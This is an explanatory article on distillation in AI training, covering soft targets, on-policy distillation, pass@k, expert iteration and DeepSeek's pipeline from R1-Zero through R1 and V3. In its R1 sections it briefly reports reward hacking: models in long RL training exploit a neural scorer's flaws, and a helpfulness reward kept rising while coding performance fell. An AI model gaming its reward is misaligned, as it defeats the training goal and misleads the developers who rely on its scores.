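# Distillation inside frontier AI training pipelines, and whether it advances the frontier

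## What does it mean to train a model on an earlier model's outputs?

A large language model is a neural network that reads text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. A program draws one token from those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again, repeating this until it has produced an essay or working code. People wrote the example answers that the first chat models learned from, but models now do much of that work. Nathan Lambert's textbook chapter *Synthetic Data & Distillation* dates the change to the arrival of models as good as GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Earlier models were too unreliable to write or check training data.

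Distillation means training one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs or token probabilities of another, the teacher. Engineers long valued it mainly as a way to turn a large model into a smaller one that is cheaper to run. AI developers now also train new models partly on the answers, probabilities and reasoning traces (the step-by-step working a model writes before its answer) of their own older models. It is disputed whether this can raise the best capability available anywhere or only reproduces, at lower cost, what a stronger process has already achieved.

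### The training stages

Training starts with pretraining, in which the network learns to predict the next token across an enormous collection of web pages, books and code. The resulting base model has absorbed a lot of information but follows instructions poorly. Alibaba pretrained its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens, many of them produced by earlier Qwen models. According to the Qwen Team's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), one Qwen2.5 model transcribed PDF documents and another cleaned up the transcripts. Qwen2.5 and its mathematics and coding variants then generated trillions more tokens of textbooks, exercises and code.

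The next stage is mid-training. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (Liu, Neubig and Xiong, 2025) defines it as any phase between pretraining and the final tuning, typically one that mixes specialised material such as code or mathematics with general text. *OctoThinker* (2025) notes that no definition is widely agreed and that the term reportedly first appeared in an OpenAI job description in mid-2024. Liu and colleagues experimented on models of up to a billion parameters. When code made up a fifth of the mid-training mix, the largest model's loss (its prediction error) after later tuning on Python fell from 2.17 to 1.89. Mixes of mathematics or general knowledge did not change that loss. The benefit therefore depends on how closely the material resembles what comes afterwards, and an earlier model can help by writing problems and solutions to order. *A Survey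 on LLM Mid-Training* (2025) reports that the specialised mid-training data of OLMo 2, an open model, is mostly synthetic, meaning that models wrote it.

The final tuning, or post-training, has two main parts. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to predict the tokens of example responses. In reinforcement learning (RL), it makes its own attempts at a task, something scores them, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. The scorer is often a verifier, which is a program (such as a set of software tests or a proof checker) or a model that judges whether an answer is correct. Developers commonly run several rounds of both SFT and RL.

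An earlier model can enter these stages in five ways.

| What the earlier model supplies | What the developer does with it | Usual stages |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Trains the new model to predict it | Pretraining, mid-training, SFT |
| Token probabilities | Trains the new model to match them | Mostly post-training |
| A filter | Drops documents or answers that the earlier model rates as poor | All |
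| A judge | Turns its scores or preferences into a reward | RL |
| Tasks | Gives the new model fresh problems to attempt | SFT, RL |

Training on an earlier model's outputs is distillation in the strict sense only when those outputs are text or token probabilities. A model used as a filter or judge gives a verdict instead, and it may well recognise a good answer that it could seldom write. People are also still involved. Lambert finds that models now write better SFT responses than most human writers can at scale, except on some of the hardest reasoning problems. Lambert also finds that leading developers still guard their human preference data as a competitive advantage, and that benchmarks still need people to establish the right answers.

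### Three forms of distillation

The oldest of the three methods trains a model on the probabilities that an earlier model, the teacher, assigns to each possible answer. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) observed in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* that the probabilities a trained network gives to wrong answers carry information. An image classifier may give a photograph of a BMW a tiny chance of being a garbage truck, but that chance is many times larger than the chance of its being a carrot. The teacher's full set of probabilities, which they called soft targets, includes this information, which an ordinary label ("BMW") omits.

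Suppose a vocabulary has just three tokens, and the text so far is "The cat sat on the".

| Next token | Teacher | Student | Push on the student from the single label "mat" | Push from the teacher's probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mat | 0.6 | 0.4 | +0.6 | +0.2 |
| sofa | 0.3 | 0.3 | −0.3 | 0 |
| moon | 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.3 | −0.2 |

The push is the target probability minus the student's own, and it gives the direction and relative size of the correction to the student's score for each token. Training on the label "mat" lowers the scores for "sofa" and "moon" equally. Training on the teacher's probabilities leaves "sofa" unchanged, because the student's probability already matches the teacher's, and moves probability from "moon" to "mat". This correction comes from minimizing the cross-entropy loss, −Σ q log p, where q is the teacher's probability for a token and p is the student's. The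 loss here is about 1.03. Its minimum is 0.90, reached when the student matches the teacher exactly. The difference of 0.13 is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another.

When the teacher gives one answer nearly all the probability, the small probabilities barely affect the loss. Hinton and colleagues therefore flattened the distribution by dividing the network's raw scores by a "temperature" before converting them to probabilities. At a temperature of 2, the teacher's 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become roughly 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. In a test on handwritten digits, a small network made 146 errors after ordinary training and 74 when it was also trained on soft targets, while its larger teacher made 67. Hinton and colleagues also removed every 3 from the student's training data. After they corrected the student's bias against 3s, it still recognised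 98.6% of those in the test set. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the teacher's probabilities for other digits.

The second form trains the student on text that the teacher wrote. *On-policy Distillation of Language Models* (Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues, 2023) describes it as supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's outputs. It has the same goal as matching probabilities but reaches it by sampling. A teacher that completes the cat sentence many times will write "mat" about six times out of ten and "moon" about once, and a student trained on enough of these completions ends up with the same proportions. The developer doesn't need access to the teacher's probabilities, and can check the text and remove bad answers before training the student on it.

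The weakness of training on a teacher's outputs is that the student only sees situations the teacher gets into. Once the student makes a mistake the teacher would not have made, it has to continue from text unlike anything in its training, and further mistakes become more likely. In a classical analysis of imitation learning, the accumulated error can grow with the square of the length of the attempt. Lambert cautions that this result applies to language models only by analogy. If the analogy holds, the problem could be serious for models that write thousands of tokens before answering.

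On-policy distillation deals with this by training the student on text it generates itself. The teacher assigns a probability to each token in that text, and training raises the probability of tokens that the teacher considers more likely than the student does and lowers the probability of the rest. If the student in the example generates "moon", the signal is log(0.1/0.3), or about −1.1; if it generates "mat", the signal is log(0.6/0.4), or about +0.4. (This minimises a KL divergence with student and teacher in reversed roles.) RL also trains the student on its own attempts, but it may provide only one score per attempt, whereas on-policy distillation provides one per token.

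*On-Policy Distillation*, a write-up by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, gives an example in which a small model treats a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan as plain arithmetic. The penalties, based on the teacher model's probabilities, were heaviest on the tokens that began the wrong lines of reasoning. The wrong final answer received no penalty, because it was predictable from the preceding text. The penalties therefore showed where the reasoning went wrong, which marking only the final answer "incorrect" would not have done.

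In all three forms, the loss is lowest when the student behaves exactly like the teacher, so the objective doesn't reward doing better. If a student outperforms its teacher, the extra ability must come from something else, such as the selection of the text, the combination of several teachers, or abilities the student already had.

### Amplification and pass@k

Amplification is any process that gets better answers from a model than it gives in one ordinary attempt. A developer can let the model reason for longer, add useful material to its context, search over possible steps, train it further with RL, or sample many answers and keep the best.

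The term comes from research on how to supervise AI systems. *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (Christiano, 2017) applied it to DeepMind's Go program. The program's network suggests moves, a search of 1,600 steps uses those suggestions to find a better move, and training teaches the network to pick that move directly, so the next search starts from better suggestions. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) extended the idea to tasks too complicated for a person to evaluate, building up a training signal by combining solutions to easier subproblems. In language models, the loop is the same cycle: amplify a model, distil the better outputs into a new one, and repeat.

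For the simplest kind of amplification, drawing many answers, the gain is easy to calculate. Let p be the chance that a model solves a problem in one attempt, or pass@1. The chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds is pass@k:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model solves a problem on 20% of its attempts (p = 0.2), the chance that it fails all 16 attempts (k = 16) is 0.8^16, or about 0.03. Its pass@16, the chance of at least one correct answer, is therefore about 97%.

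The formula holds for a single problem but misleads when applied to a benchmark average. A model that scores 20% on a benchmark might have a one-in-five chance on every problem, in which case sixteen attempts raise its score to 97%. Or it might always solve a fifth of the problems and never solve the others, in which case sixteen attempts leave it at 20%. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, also show that putting a measured pass@1 into the formula gives a biased estimate. They instead draw n attempts per problem, where n is at least k, count the c correct ones, and average 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k) over the problems. C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, so the fraction is the probability that k attempts picked at random from the n are all wrong.

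Most of the benefit of repeated sampling depends on having a good verifier to identify which answers are correct. In the same work, an early OpenAI coding model solved 37.7% of 164 programming problems in one attempt. With 100 attempts, at least one passed the tests on 77.5% of the problems. Choosing the attempt to which the model gave the highest average probability, without running the tests, solved only 44.5%. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) found a wider gap on mathematics problems. When the number of samples from a small Llama 3 model increased from 100 to 10,000, the share of problems with at least one correct sample rose from 82.9% to 98.44%. Majority voting and learned scoring models, which had to pick an answer without knowing the right one, improved from 40.50% to 41.41% at best.

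### The frontier and the cost of reaching it

The absolute frontier is the highest capability any model has reached at any cost. Much of what distillation achieves is instead to lower the cost of reaching a given capability. In a speech-recognition experiment by Hinton and colleagues, a single network classified 58.9% of sound frames correctly, averaging the predictions of ten such networks gave 61.1%, and a single network distilled from the ten scored 60.8%. The distilled network kept most of the gain at about a tenth of the running cost, but it did not exceed the accuracy of the ten networks combined.

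Qwen3 shows the same pattern on a larger scale. Thinking Machines Lab cites the Qwen team's figures for an 8-billion-parameter model on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. RL raised the model's score to 67.6% in 17,920 hours of processor time, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% in 1,800 hours. But the largest Qwen3 model already scored 85.7%.

A student that only matches its teacher can only lower the cost of a capability, because the teacher had already reached that level. This holds even when nobody outside the company has seen the teacher. Lambert describes laboratories that train a large model, keep it internal and use it to improve others. When one of those other models is released, the public may credit it with a leap in capability that happened earlier, in a model too expensive to sell.

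Amplification makes it harder to judge whether a student advances the frontier. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues, Brown and colleagues raised a DeepSeek model's score from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250, when the best single-attempt system scored 43%. "At any cost" includes making 250 attempts, so the 56% counts towards the frontier, at least where users have tests as good as the benchmark's to pick out the attempt that works. If a later student solved 56% in one attempt, only the cost would have fallen. The frontier would move when someone amplified that student in turn and got past 56%.

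### Own models and competitors' models

In everyday use, "distillation" often means training on the outputs of a rival's model. Lambert's *Lecture 7* gives the common complaint that Chinese models distil from GPT and Claude as an example. The training step can be the same as when a developer distils from its own model, but the developer has access to more data. A company that copies a closed model usually gets only text, and closed services have stopped returning full reasoning traces. A developer working with its own models has the traces, the probabilities and every intermediate checkpoint. Token-by-token comparison also generally requires the models to share a tokenizer, the scheme that cuts text into tokens, and a developer's own models tend to do so.

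The two practices also affect the frontier differently. A copier is catching up with a stronger model, but the leading developer has no stronger model to learn from, as Lambert points out, so it has to make a better teacher out of what it already has. One way is to add a hint to the model's context, then train the same model to reproduce the improved behaviour without the hint. Another is further RL. DeepSeek, for example, trained R1 partly on the outputs of R1-Zero, a model it had trained by RL alone. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), a survey of published recipes, notes that the teachers in newer recipes are usually copies of the student's base model, each trained further in a single field, and so are no bigger than the student.

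Whether all this raises the absolute frontier depends on three questions. The first is whether distillation alone can produce a student that does better than the models it imitates, and if so, where the improvement comes from. The second is whether amplification finds answers the model could not produce before, or only makes it more reliable at producing answers it already found occasionally. The third is whether the gains build up over rounds, with each new model a better starting point for the next, or run out and leave later models to inherit the errors.

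## How did DeepSeek-R1 use the outputs of R1-Zero, and what did it gain?

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, with a detailed account of how it had trained it. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Lambert calls this the clearest documentation of such a recipe. R1 and its predecessor, R1-Zero, both started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model with 671 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), of which 37 billion are active for any one token. R1 is a useful test case for distillation because it is the same size as its teacher, R1-Zero, so any improvement over R1-Zero can't come from a larger network.

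*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature*, describes the method. DeepSeek's longer version, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), includes a supplement with the data recipes, settings and costs.

### Training R1-Zero

For R1-Zero, Guo and colleagues skipped the SFT that usually comes before RL because they hypothesized that human styles of reasoning would limit what the model tried. They gave the model problems and a short instruction to write its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another. A program scored each attempt on whether the answer was correct and whether it followed the format, with equal weight. The program compared final answers in mathematics with a reference and ran tests on code. They did not use a neural network as a scorer at this stage because, in their experience, a model in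 long RL training learns to exploit such a scorer's flaws, which is known as reward hacking.

*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, an outside study from April 2025, describes the training problems as coming from unknown sources. The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1* now breaks down the reasoning problems DeepSeek used for RL: 26,000 in mathematics, 17,000 from programming contests, 8,000 bug fixes, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic puzzles. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because their correctness is hard to check.

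The algorithm that turns the scores into training is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each problem the model writes a group of answers, 16 in this case, and GRPO compares each answer's reward r with those of the whole group. The result is the answer's advantage:

A = (r − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right and score 1, while the other 12 score 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.43, or +1.73, and each wrong one has −0.58. Training raises the probability of the tokens in the right answers and lowers it for those in the wrong ones, in proportion to these advantages. If all 16 answers also earn the format point, every score rises by the same amount as the mean, so the advantages don't change.

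| Right answers out of 16 | Advantage of each right answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 |
| 0 or 16 | no signal | no signal |

A rare success affects training much more than a routine one. If all the answers in a group are right, or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the problem. R1-Zero could therefore learn only from problems it solved at least once in a group. By the pass@k formula, a model that solves a problem 1% of the time will get at least one right answer in about 15% of groups.

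GRPO limits how much the model changes in two ways. It multiplies each advantage by the ratio of the answer's probability under the current model to its probability under the version that generated it, and limits how much changes in that ratio can affect the update. It also subtracts a small KL penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model, which DeepSeek replaced every 400 steps. Unlike GRPO, the older algorithm PPO trains a second network, usually about as large as the model, to predict the final reward from a partly written answer. DeepSeek argues that this is especially hard for long reasoning, because the model may later retract what it has written. In DeepSeek's own comparison on mathematics problems, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at its usual setting but came close after careful tuning, so GRPO's main benefit is that it saves computing resources.

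R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps of 512 answers each, or about 5.3 million scored attempts. Its pass@1 on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and taking the most common of 16 answers raised that to 86.7%. Its reasoning traces grew longer during training, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as frequent. Part of the improvement came after DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens at step 8,200, when both score and answer length jumped.

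The method also needed a strong base model. When DeepSeek tried it on models of 7 and 16 billion parameters, their answers became longer and more repetitive without any meaningful gain on AIME. This result fits an explanation from the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models doesn't provide all the answers*. He says training can make the right answer the most probable one if it is already among the base model's 15 most probable guesses.

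However, R1-Zero was a poor product. It mixed English and Chinese within a single trace, its reasoning was hard to read, and its closing summary gave only the answer. It scored 46.6% on IF-Eval, a test of following explicit instructions, while DeepSeek-V3, the ordinary chat model DeepSeek built on the same base, scored 86.1%.

### Turning R1-Zero's traces into R1

DeepSeek made R1 in four further steps, and gave the intermediate models the names Dev1, Dev2 and Dev3.

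| Model | Starts from | Training |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | V3-Base | RL on problems with checkable answers |
| Dev1 | V3-Base | SFT on thousands of rewritten R1-Zero traces |
| Dev2 | Dev1 | RL, with an added reward for keeping to one language |
| Dev3 | V3-Base | SFT on about 600,000 reasoning examples selected from Dev2's answers, plus about 200,000 others |
| R1 | Dev3 | RL on reasoning problems and general requests |

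DeepSeek calls the rewritten traces "cold-start" data because they give RL a better starting point than the raw base model. It collected thousands of varied problems, sampled several R1-Zero traces for each at a temperature of 1.0, and kept the readable ones that ended in a correct answer. Software checked the answers by comparing mathematical expressions, and removed traces that were repetitive or mixed languages. Human annotators rewrote some traces in a conversational style. DeepSeek then gave a language model these examples so it could rewrite more traces the same way, and people checked the results. DeepSeek-V3 also translated passages that weren't in the question's language and wrote a clean solution after each trace, with instructions not to add any reasoning.

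According to the supplement, DeepSeek rewrote R1-Zero's traces mainly to improve the product. Users find reasoning more engaging when it reads like a person thinking aloud, so R1 tends to write "I" where R1-Zero wrote "we" or avoided pronouns. DeepSeek warns that this style may earn unwarranted trust. It also acknowledges that R1-Zero's raw traces may have "potential that extends beyond the limitations of current human priors", which rewriting could remove. The size of the set is uncertain, since DeepSeek writes of thousands of examples and Lambert's book gives more than 100,000.

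DeepSeek trained Dev2 by applying RL to Dev1, with a new language reward equal to the share of words in the trace that belonged to the intended language. In DeepSeek's test on a 7-billion-parameter model, this reward stopped the drift towards mixed languages and left mathematics scores about the same, but slightly lowered coding scores.

DeepSeek then used Dev2 as the teacher. It sampled several answers from Dev2 for each of a large set of problems and kept only the correct ones (rejection sampling). The set now included problems that a program could not mark, so DeepSeek-V3 compared those answers with a reference. DeepSeek also removed traces with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code. Another 200,000 or so examples covered writing, factual questions, translation and software engineering, and many of these came from V3's training data. The full set had 804,745 examples, about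 half of them in mathematics and a quarter in code. At an average of 5,355 tokens each, they total roughly 4.3 billion tokens, compared with 14.8 trillion in V3-Base's pretraining.

DeepSeek made Dev3 by fine-tuning V3-Base on this set. The supplement in *DeepSeek-R1* says that both rounds of SFT started from V3-Base, although *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey updated since R1's release, has the second round continue from the RL checkpoint, which would be Dev2. Because Dev3 started from the base model, it never went through RL, and it learned whatever it has of Dev2's reasoning by imitation.

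The last stage was 1,700 steps of RL. DeepSeek kept rule-based rewards for reasoning problems. For general requests, it used neural reward models trained to recognise helpful and safe answers, but only in the final 400 steps. In a longer run, the reward from the helpfulness model kept rising while performance on Codeforces, a programming-contest site, fell.

### What changed from stage to stage

Guo and colleagues report scores for all five models on 20 benchmarks, a selection of which appears below. CNMO 2024 is a Chinese mathematics competition, and GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions. LiveCodeBench uses contest programming problems, Aider-Polyglot tests code editing, and AlpacaEval 2.0 uses another model to judge open-ended answers. All figures are percentages except the Codeforces rating, which works like a chess rating.

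| Benchmark | R1-Zero | Dev1 | Dev2 | Dev3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 64.6 | 65.9 |
| Codeforces rating | 1444 | 1534 | 1687 | 1746 | 2029 |
| Aider-Polyglot | 12.2 | 6.7 | 25.6 | 44.8 | 53.3 |
| IF-Eval | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
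| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |

The Dev1 column is evidence that a model can learn a skill from another model's outputs with much less training than the skill took to discover. V3-Base scored 15.6% on AIME at the start of R1-Zero's training. A new copy of V3-Base reached 59.0% after imitating a small set of rewritten traces. That gain is about 70% of the improvement that R1-Zero needed millions of scored attempts to make. Guo and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to the small size of the set.

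Comparing Dev2 with Dev3 is the closest thing here to comparing a teacher with its student. Dev3 beat Dev2 on 13 of the 20 benchmarks, including AIME (by 4.1 points), CNMO (by 3.4 points) and Codeforces (by 59 rating points). It solved 33.2% of the hardest LiveCodeBench problems, against Dev2's 30.4%, but did slightly worse on the medium-difficulty ones. Its scores fell most on C-Eval, a set of Chinese exam questions (from 91.9% to 86.4%), and SimpleQA, a test of factual recall (from 28.2% to 24.9%).

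Selection probably explains the extra points on reasoning, which imitation alone doesn't account for. Dev2 got about a quarter of its AIME attempts wrong, but DeepSeek had removed solutions with wrong answers from the training set, so Dev3 imitated only Dev2 solutions that reached the right answer.

Besides selection, Dev3's training added new kinds of reasoning problems, 200,000 examples that did not come from Dev2, and a fresh start from the base model. Guo and colleagues credit the general and software-engineering material for the jump on Aider-Polyglot. DeepSeek does not report training V3-Base on Dev2's unselected answers to the same problems, which would have isolated the effect of selection. It also does not report spending the same processor time on more RL for Dev2, which would have tested whether distillation was the best use of that time.

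The significance tests don't settle the matter either. Guo and colleagues print a score in bold when it is "statistically significant" at the 1% level, but don't state which models they compared. No row has more than one bold score and Dev3 has none, so the table marks none of Dev3's gains over Dev2 as significant. R1 has 13 bold scores out of 21 rows (Codeforces takes up two), R1-Zero has three and Dev2 has one. R1's 82.5% on FRAMES, a test of answering questions from long documents, is in bold although R1-Zero scored 82.3%, so the test probably wasn't always against the runner-up. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so Dev3's 4.1-point lead is little more than one problem. DeepSeek averaged 64 attempts at each problem, which reduces the effect of chance in individual attempts but not in which problems the competition included.

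DeepSeek also trained smaller models on the same 800,000 examples, again by SFT alone. The students built on Qwen2.5 scored 28.9% on AIME at 1.5 billion parameters, 55.5% at 7 billion, 69.7% at 14 billion and 72.6% at 32 billion, and one built on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored 70.0%. Dev2, the teacher that produced the reasoning examples, scored 74.0%, and only the student built on V3-Base beat it. Training on selected examples was evidently not enough by itself for a student to beat its teacher, and the student's base model also mattered.

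DeepSeek also trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model using RL without distillation. After more than 10,000 steps, it scored 47.0% on AIME, compared with 72.6% for the distilled version. Distillation can thus teach a small model reasoning that would have been hard for it to learn through RL alone. DeepSeek considers distillation economical and effective, but expects that going beyond human intelligence may still require stronger base models and more RL.

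In R1's own pipeline, the biggest gains on the hardest tasks came from RL. It added 15 points on AIME between Dev1 and Dev2. Between Dev3 and R1, it added 283 points to the Codeforces rating, compared with 59 from the second SFT. Those 283 points are nearly half of the rise from R1-Zero's 1444 to R1's 2029, though Guo and colleagues describe the last stage's improvements in code and mathematics as marginal.

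R1 still trailed R1-Zero by 9.3 points on CNMO and 4.3 on GPQA Diamond. Guo and colleagues explain Dev1's losses but not why these two persisted in the final model. Rewriting the traces may have lowered the scores, as may the language reward. R1-Zero also did far more RL on reasoning problems alone, and by the end of it the limit on answer length was twice that of R1's first RL stage. DeepSeek changed all of these together and trained no version of R1 without R1-Zero's traces, so we can't tell from the scores how much each change contributed to the losses or how much the traces helped.

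R1 clearly raised the highest capability DeepSeek had reached in programming, but the evidence that it did so in competition mathematics is weak, even leaving CNMO aside. R1's single-attempt score on AIME was 1.9 points higher than R1-Zero's. With a majority vote, however, R1 reached 86.7%, or 26 of the 30 problems, the same score R1-Zero had reached with a vote over 16 answers. With 64 attempts, R1 found a correct answer to 27 problems.

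R1 also performed about as well as OpenAI's o1, the leading published reasoning model it was compared with. It scored 79.8% on AIME to o1's 79.2%, and 65.9% on LiveCodeBench to o1's 63.4%, but its Codeforces rating was slightly lower. It also fell short of o1's 75.7% on GPQA Diamond, a score R1-Zero had matched.

The cost saving is easier to establish. Training R1-Zero took 101,000 hours of processor time, while creating the SFT data took 5,000 and training R1 took 41,000. Once R1-Zero existed, DeepSeek could produce a more usable model, better on most benchmarks, for less than half of R1-Zero's cost. At DeepSeek's assumed rental price of $2 an hour, the three stages cost $294,000 in total, excluding V3-Base and the preparatory experiments on smaller models.

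### The exchange between V3 and R1

DeepSeek used V3 to help train R1, but an earlier R1 had already contributed to V3's training. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek used an internal R1 model to help generate the reasoning data for V3's SFT. That model's answers were accurate but too long, badly formatted and prone to overthinking. To keep the accuracy without these faults, DeepSeek put an intermediate model between R1 and V3.

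For each field, such as mathematics or code, DeepSeek trained an expert model with SFT and then RL. The SFT data included each problem twice, once with an ordinary answer and once with R1's answer and a system prompt to reflect and check the work. During RL, the expert sampled at a high temperature, which let it blend the two styles. After hundreds of steps, it used R1's patterns even without the system prompt. DeepSeek then sampled answers from the experts, selected the good ones and trained V3 on them. For creative writing, role-play and simple questions, the older DeepSeek-V2.5 wrote the answers and people checked them. *DeepSeek* (2025), a survey of the company's models, reports that the combined set had 1.5 million examples.

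DeepSeek measured the effect on V2.5 rather than V3, training one version of V2.5 on short worked solutions and another on data from the experts.

| Training data for V2.5 | MATH-500 score | Average length (tokens) | LiveCodeBench score | Average length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short solutions | 74.6% | 769 | 31.1% | 718 |
| Expert data derived from R1 | 83.2% | 1,510 | 37.4% | 783 |

On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, the answers nearly doubled in length, so some of the gain may come from longer reasoning. Longer reasoning is a weaker explanation for the gain on code, where the score rose by 6.3 points but the answers were only 9% longer. For V3, DeepSeek chose distillation settings that balanced accuracy against length. V3 scored 39.2% on AIME, far above V2.5's 16.7% but far below R1. V3 also had a new and much larger base model than V2.5, so only part of the improvement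 over V2.5 can come from R1.

V3 then contributed to nearly every stage of R1's training. It edited the cold-start traces, judged answers that a program could not mark, and supplied much of the general SFT data. It also compared pairs of answers to produce the 66,000 preferences used for R1's helpfulness reward. V2.5 wrote programs that generated test cases for 7,655 contest problems. DeepSeek used correct human submissions to remove faulty tests, then selected tests that incorrect submissions failed.

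An internal R1 helped train V3, and V3's edits, judgments and examples then helped train the released R1, so the internal model indirectly influenced the released one. Earlier models had much less influence on R1-Zero. It started from V3-Base, before V3's SFT, and DeepSeek had added no model-written text to the base model's pretraining data, although the web pages it collected contained some. R1-Zero's rise from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME depended less on earlier models than any other gain in this pipeline did.

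## How can a model be trained on its own answers and improve?

DeepSeek sampled answers from one model, Dev2, kept the correct ones, and made them the bulk of the next model's training data (about 600,000 examples). It did this once. Researchers call the repeated version expert iteration. With a language model, each round has four steps:

1. Sample several answers to each problem in a pool.
2. Run a verifier, which gives each answer a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
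3. Discard the answers with a reward of 0.
4. Train a model to predict the remaining answers, using ordinary SFT.

The new model then writes the answers for the next round. Steps 1 to 3 are rejection sampling, which amplifies the model, and step 4 is distillation. Developers often start step 4 from the original base model each time, not from the latest one. *Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues, 2023) found that starting from the base model did about as well as starting from the latest one on the coding problems the models were trained for, and much better on a separate coding test.

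It may seem odd that a model can learn anything from text it could already write. The explanation is in how filtering changes the probabilities. Let π(y|x) be the probability that the model gives answer y to problem x, and r(x,y) the reward. The answers that survive the filter follow a new distribution:

q(y|x) = π(y|x) r(x,y) / p, where p = Σ π(y|x) r(x,y)

If p is the model's chance of answering correctly (pass@1), filtering out wrong answers multiplies the probability of each right answer by 1/p. Suppose a model writes a short correct solution 15% of the time, a long correct one 5% of the time, and a wrong answer otherwise. Then p is 0.2, and the filtered data contains 75% short solutions and 25% long ones. SFT moves the model towards those proportions.

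If the verifier passed everything, q would equal π and training would, on average, leave the model unchanged. The new information therefore comes from the verifier. The amount is the KL divergence of q from π, which is log₂(1/p) bits, or about 2.3 bits in this example.

Filtering keeps the three-to-one ratio between the short and long solutions, so a verifier that checks only final answers boosts a lucky guess by the same factor as a sound argument. Filtering also can't add an answer that the model had no chance of writing, because q is zero wherever π is zero. Researchers disagree about whether the loop as a whole can go beyond the base model's abilities.

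Singh and colleagues derive the same target from expectation-maximization, a standard statistical method. The method alternates between computing q and fitting the model to it, and neither step can reduce a lower bound on the log of the model's success rate. This guarantee covers only the training problems and assumes that both steps are exact. If the fit were exact, one round would bring p to 1 on every problem the model could solve at all, and a second round would add nothing. Further rounds help because training is inexact, and because training on solved problems can also help the model solve others, which gives later rounds new correct answers to train on.

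### How this differs from reinforcement learning

The simplest RL method, the policy gradient, changes the model's parameters in the direction given by the average of r(x,y) ∇log π(y|x), where ∇log π(y|x) is the direction that raises the probability of answer y fastest. When r is 0 for wrong answers, they add nothing to the average, so the update is the same as SFT on the right ones. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) points this out about its own version of the loop.

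After that first update, expert iteration keeps training on a fixed batch of answers from the previous model, whereas RL keeps drawing new answers from the latest one. Singh and colleagues prefer the fixed batch for large models because it separates collecting data from training. Most RL algorithms also subtract a baseline from the reward. In the GRPO example from R1-Zero, where 4 of 16 answers were right, each wrong answer had an advantage of −0.58, so training made those answers less likely.

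When 12 of 16 samples are wrong, the baseline lets RL learn from those 12, which filtering discards. The baseline would make no difference with unlimited samples, because raising the probability of right answers necessarily lowers the probability of wrong ones.

### A round on easy, medium and hard problems

Take a pool of 300 problems, 100 at each of three levels of difficulty, and sample 32 answers to each. These are the expected results:

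| | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 90% | 50% | 1% |
| Right answers out of 3,200 | 2,880 | 1,600 | 32 |
| Share of all right answers | 64% | 35% | 1% |
| Problems solved at least once | 100 | 100 | 27 or 28 |
| Answers left after a cap of 10 per problem | 1,000 | about 1,000 | 32 |
| Share after the cap | 49% | 49% | 2% |
| Information from the verifier, per right answer | 0.15 bits | 1 bit | 6.6 bits |

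Without a cap, nearly two-thirds of the training data is answers to problems the model already gets right nine times out of ten. There are only 32 right answers to hard problems, though each carries over 40 times as much information as a right answer to an easy one.

Singh and colleagues sampled 32 answers to each mathematics problem and kept at most 10 correct ones. In the example, this cap balances easy and medium problems but leaves hard ones with 2% of the kept answers. Keeping one answer per solved problem would raise that share to about 12%. Collecting ten correct answers to each hard problem would take around 100,000 attempts, compared with 9,600 for the whole pool, so developers who want that many have to use most of their samples on hard problems.

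Rebalancing also changes the training objective. Training on every right answer pushes up the average success rate, while training on an equal number of right answers per problem pushes up the average logarithm of the success rate. Improving from 1% to 2% on a problem raises that logarithm as much as improving from 50% to 100%.

Now suppose the round raises the success rate on hard problems from 1% to 3%. In the next round, 32 attempts at each of the 100 hard problems would solve about 62 of them at least once and produce about 96 right answers. One round can therefore give the next more right answers to train on. In the experiments by Singh and colleagues, the biggest gains were on problems the original model solved between 25% and 75% of the time.

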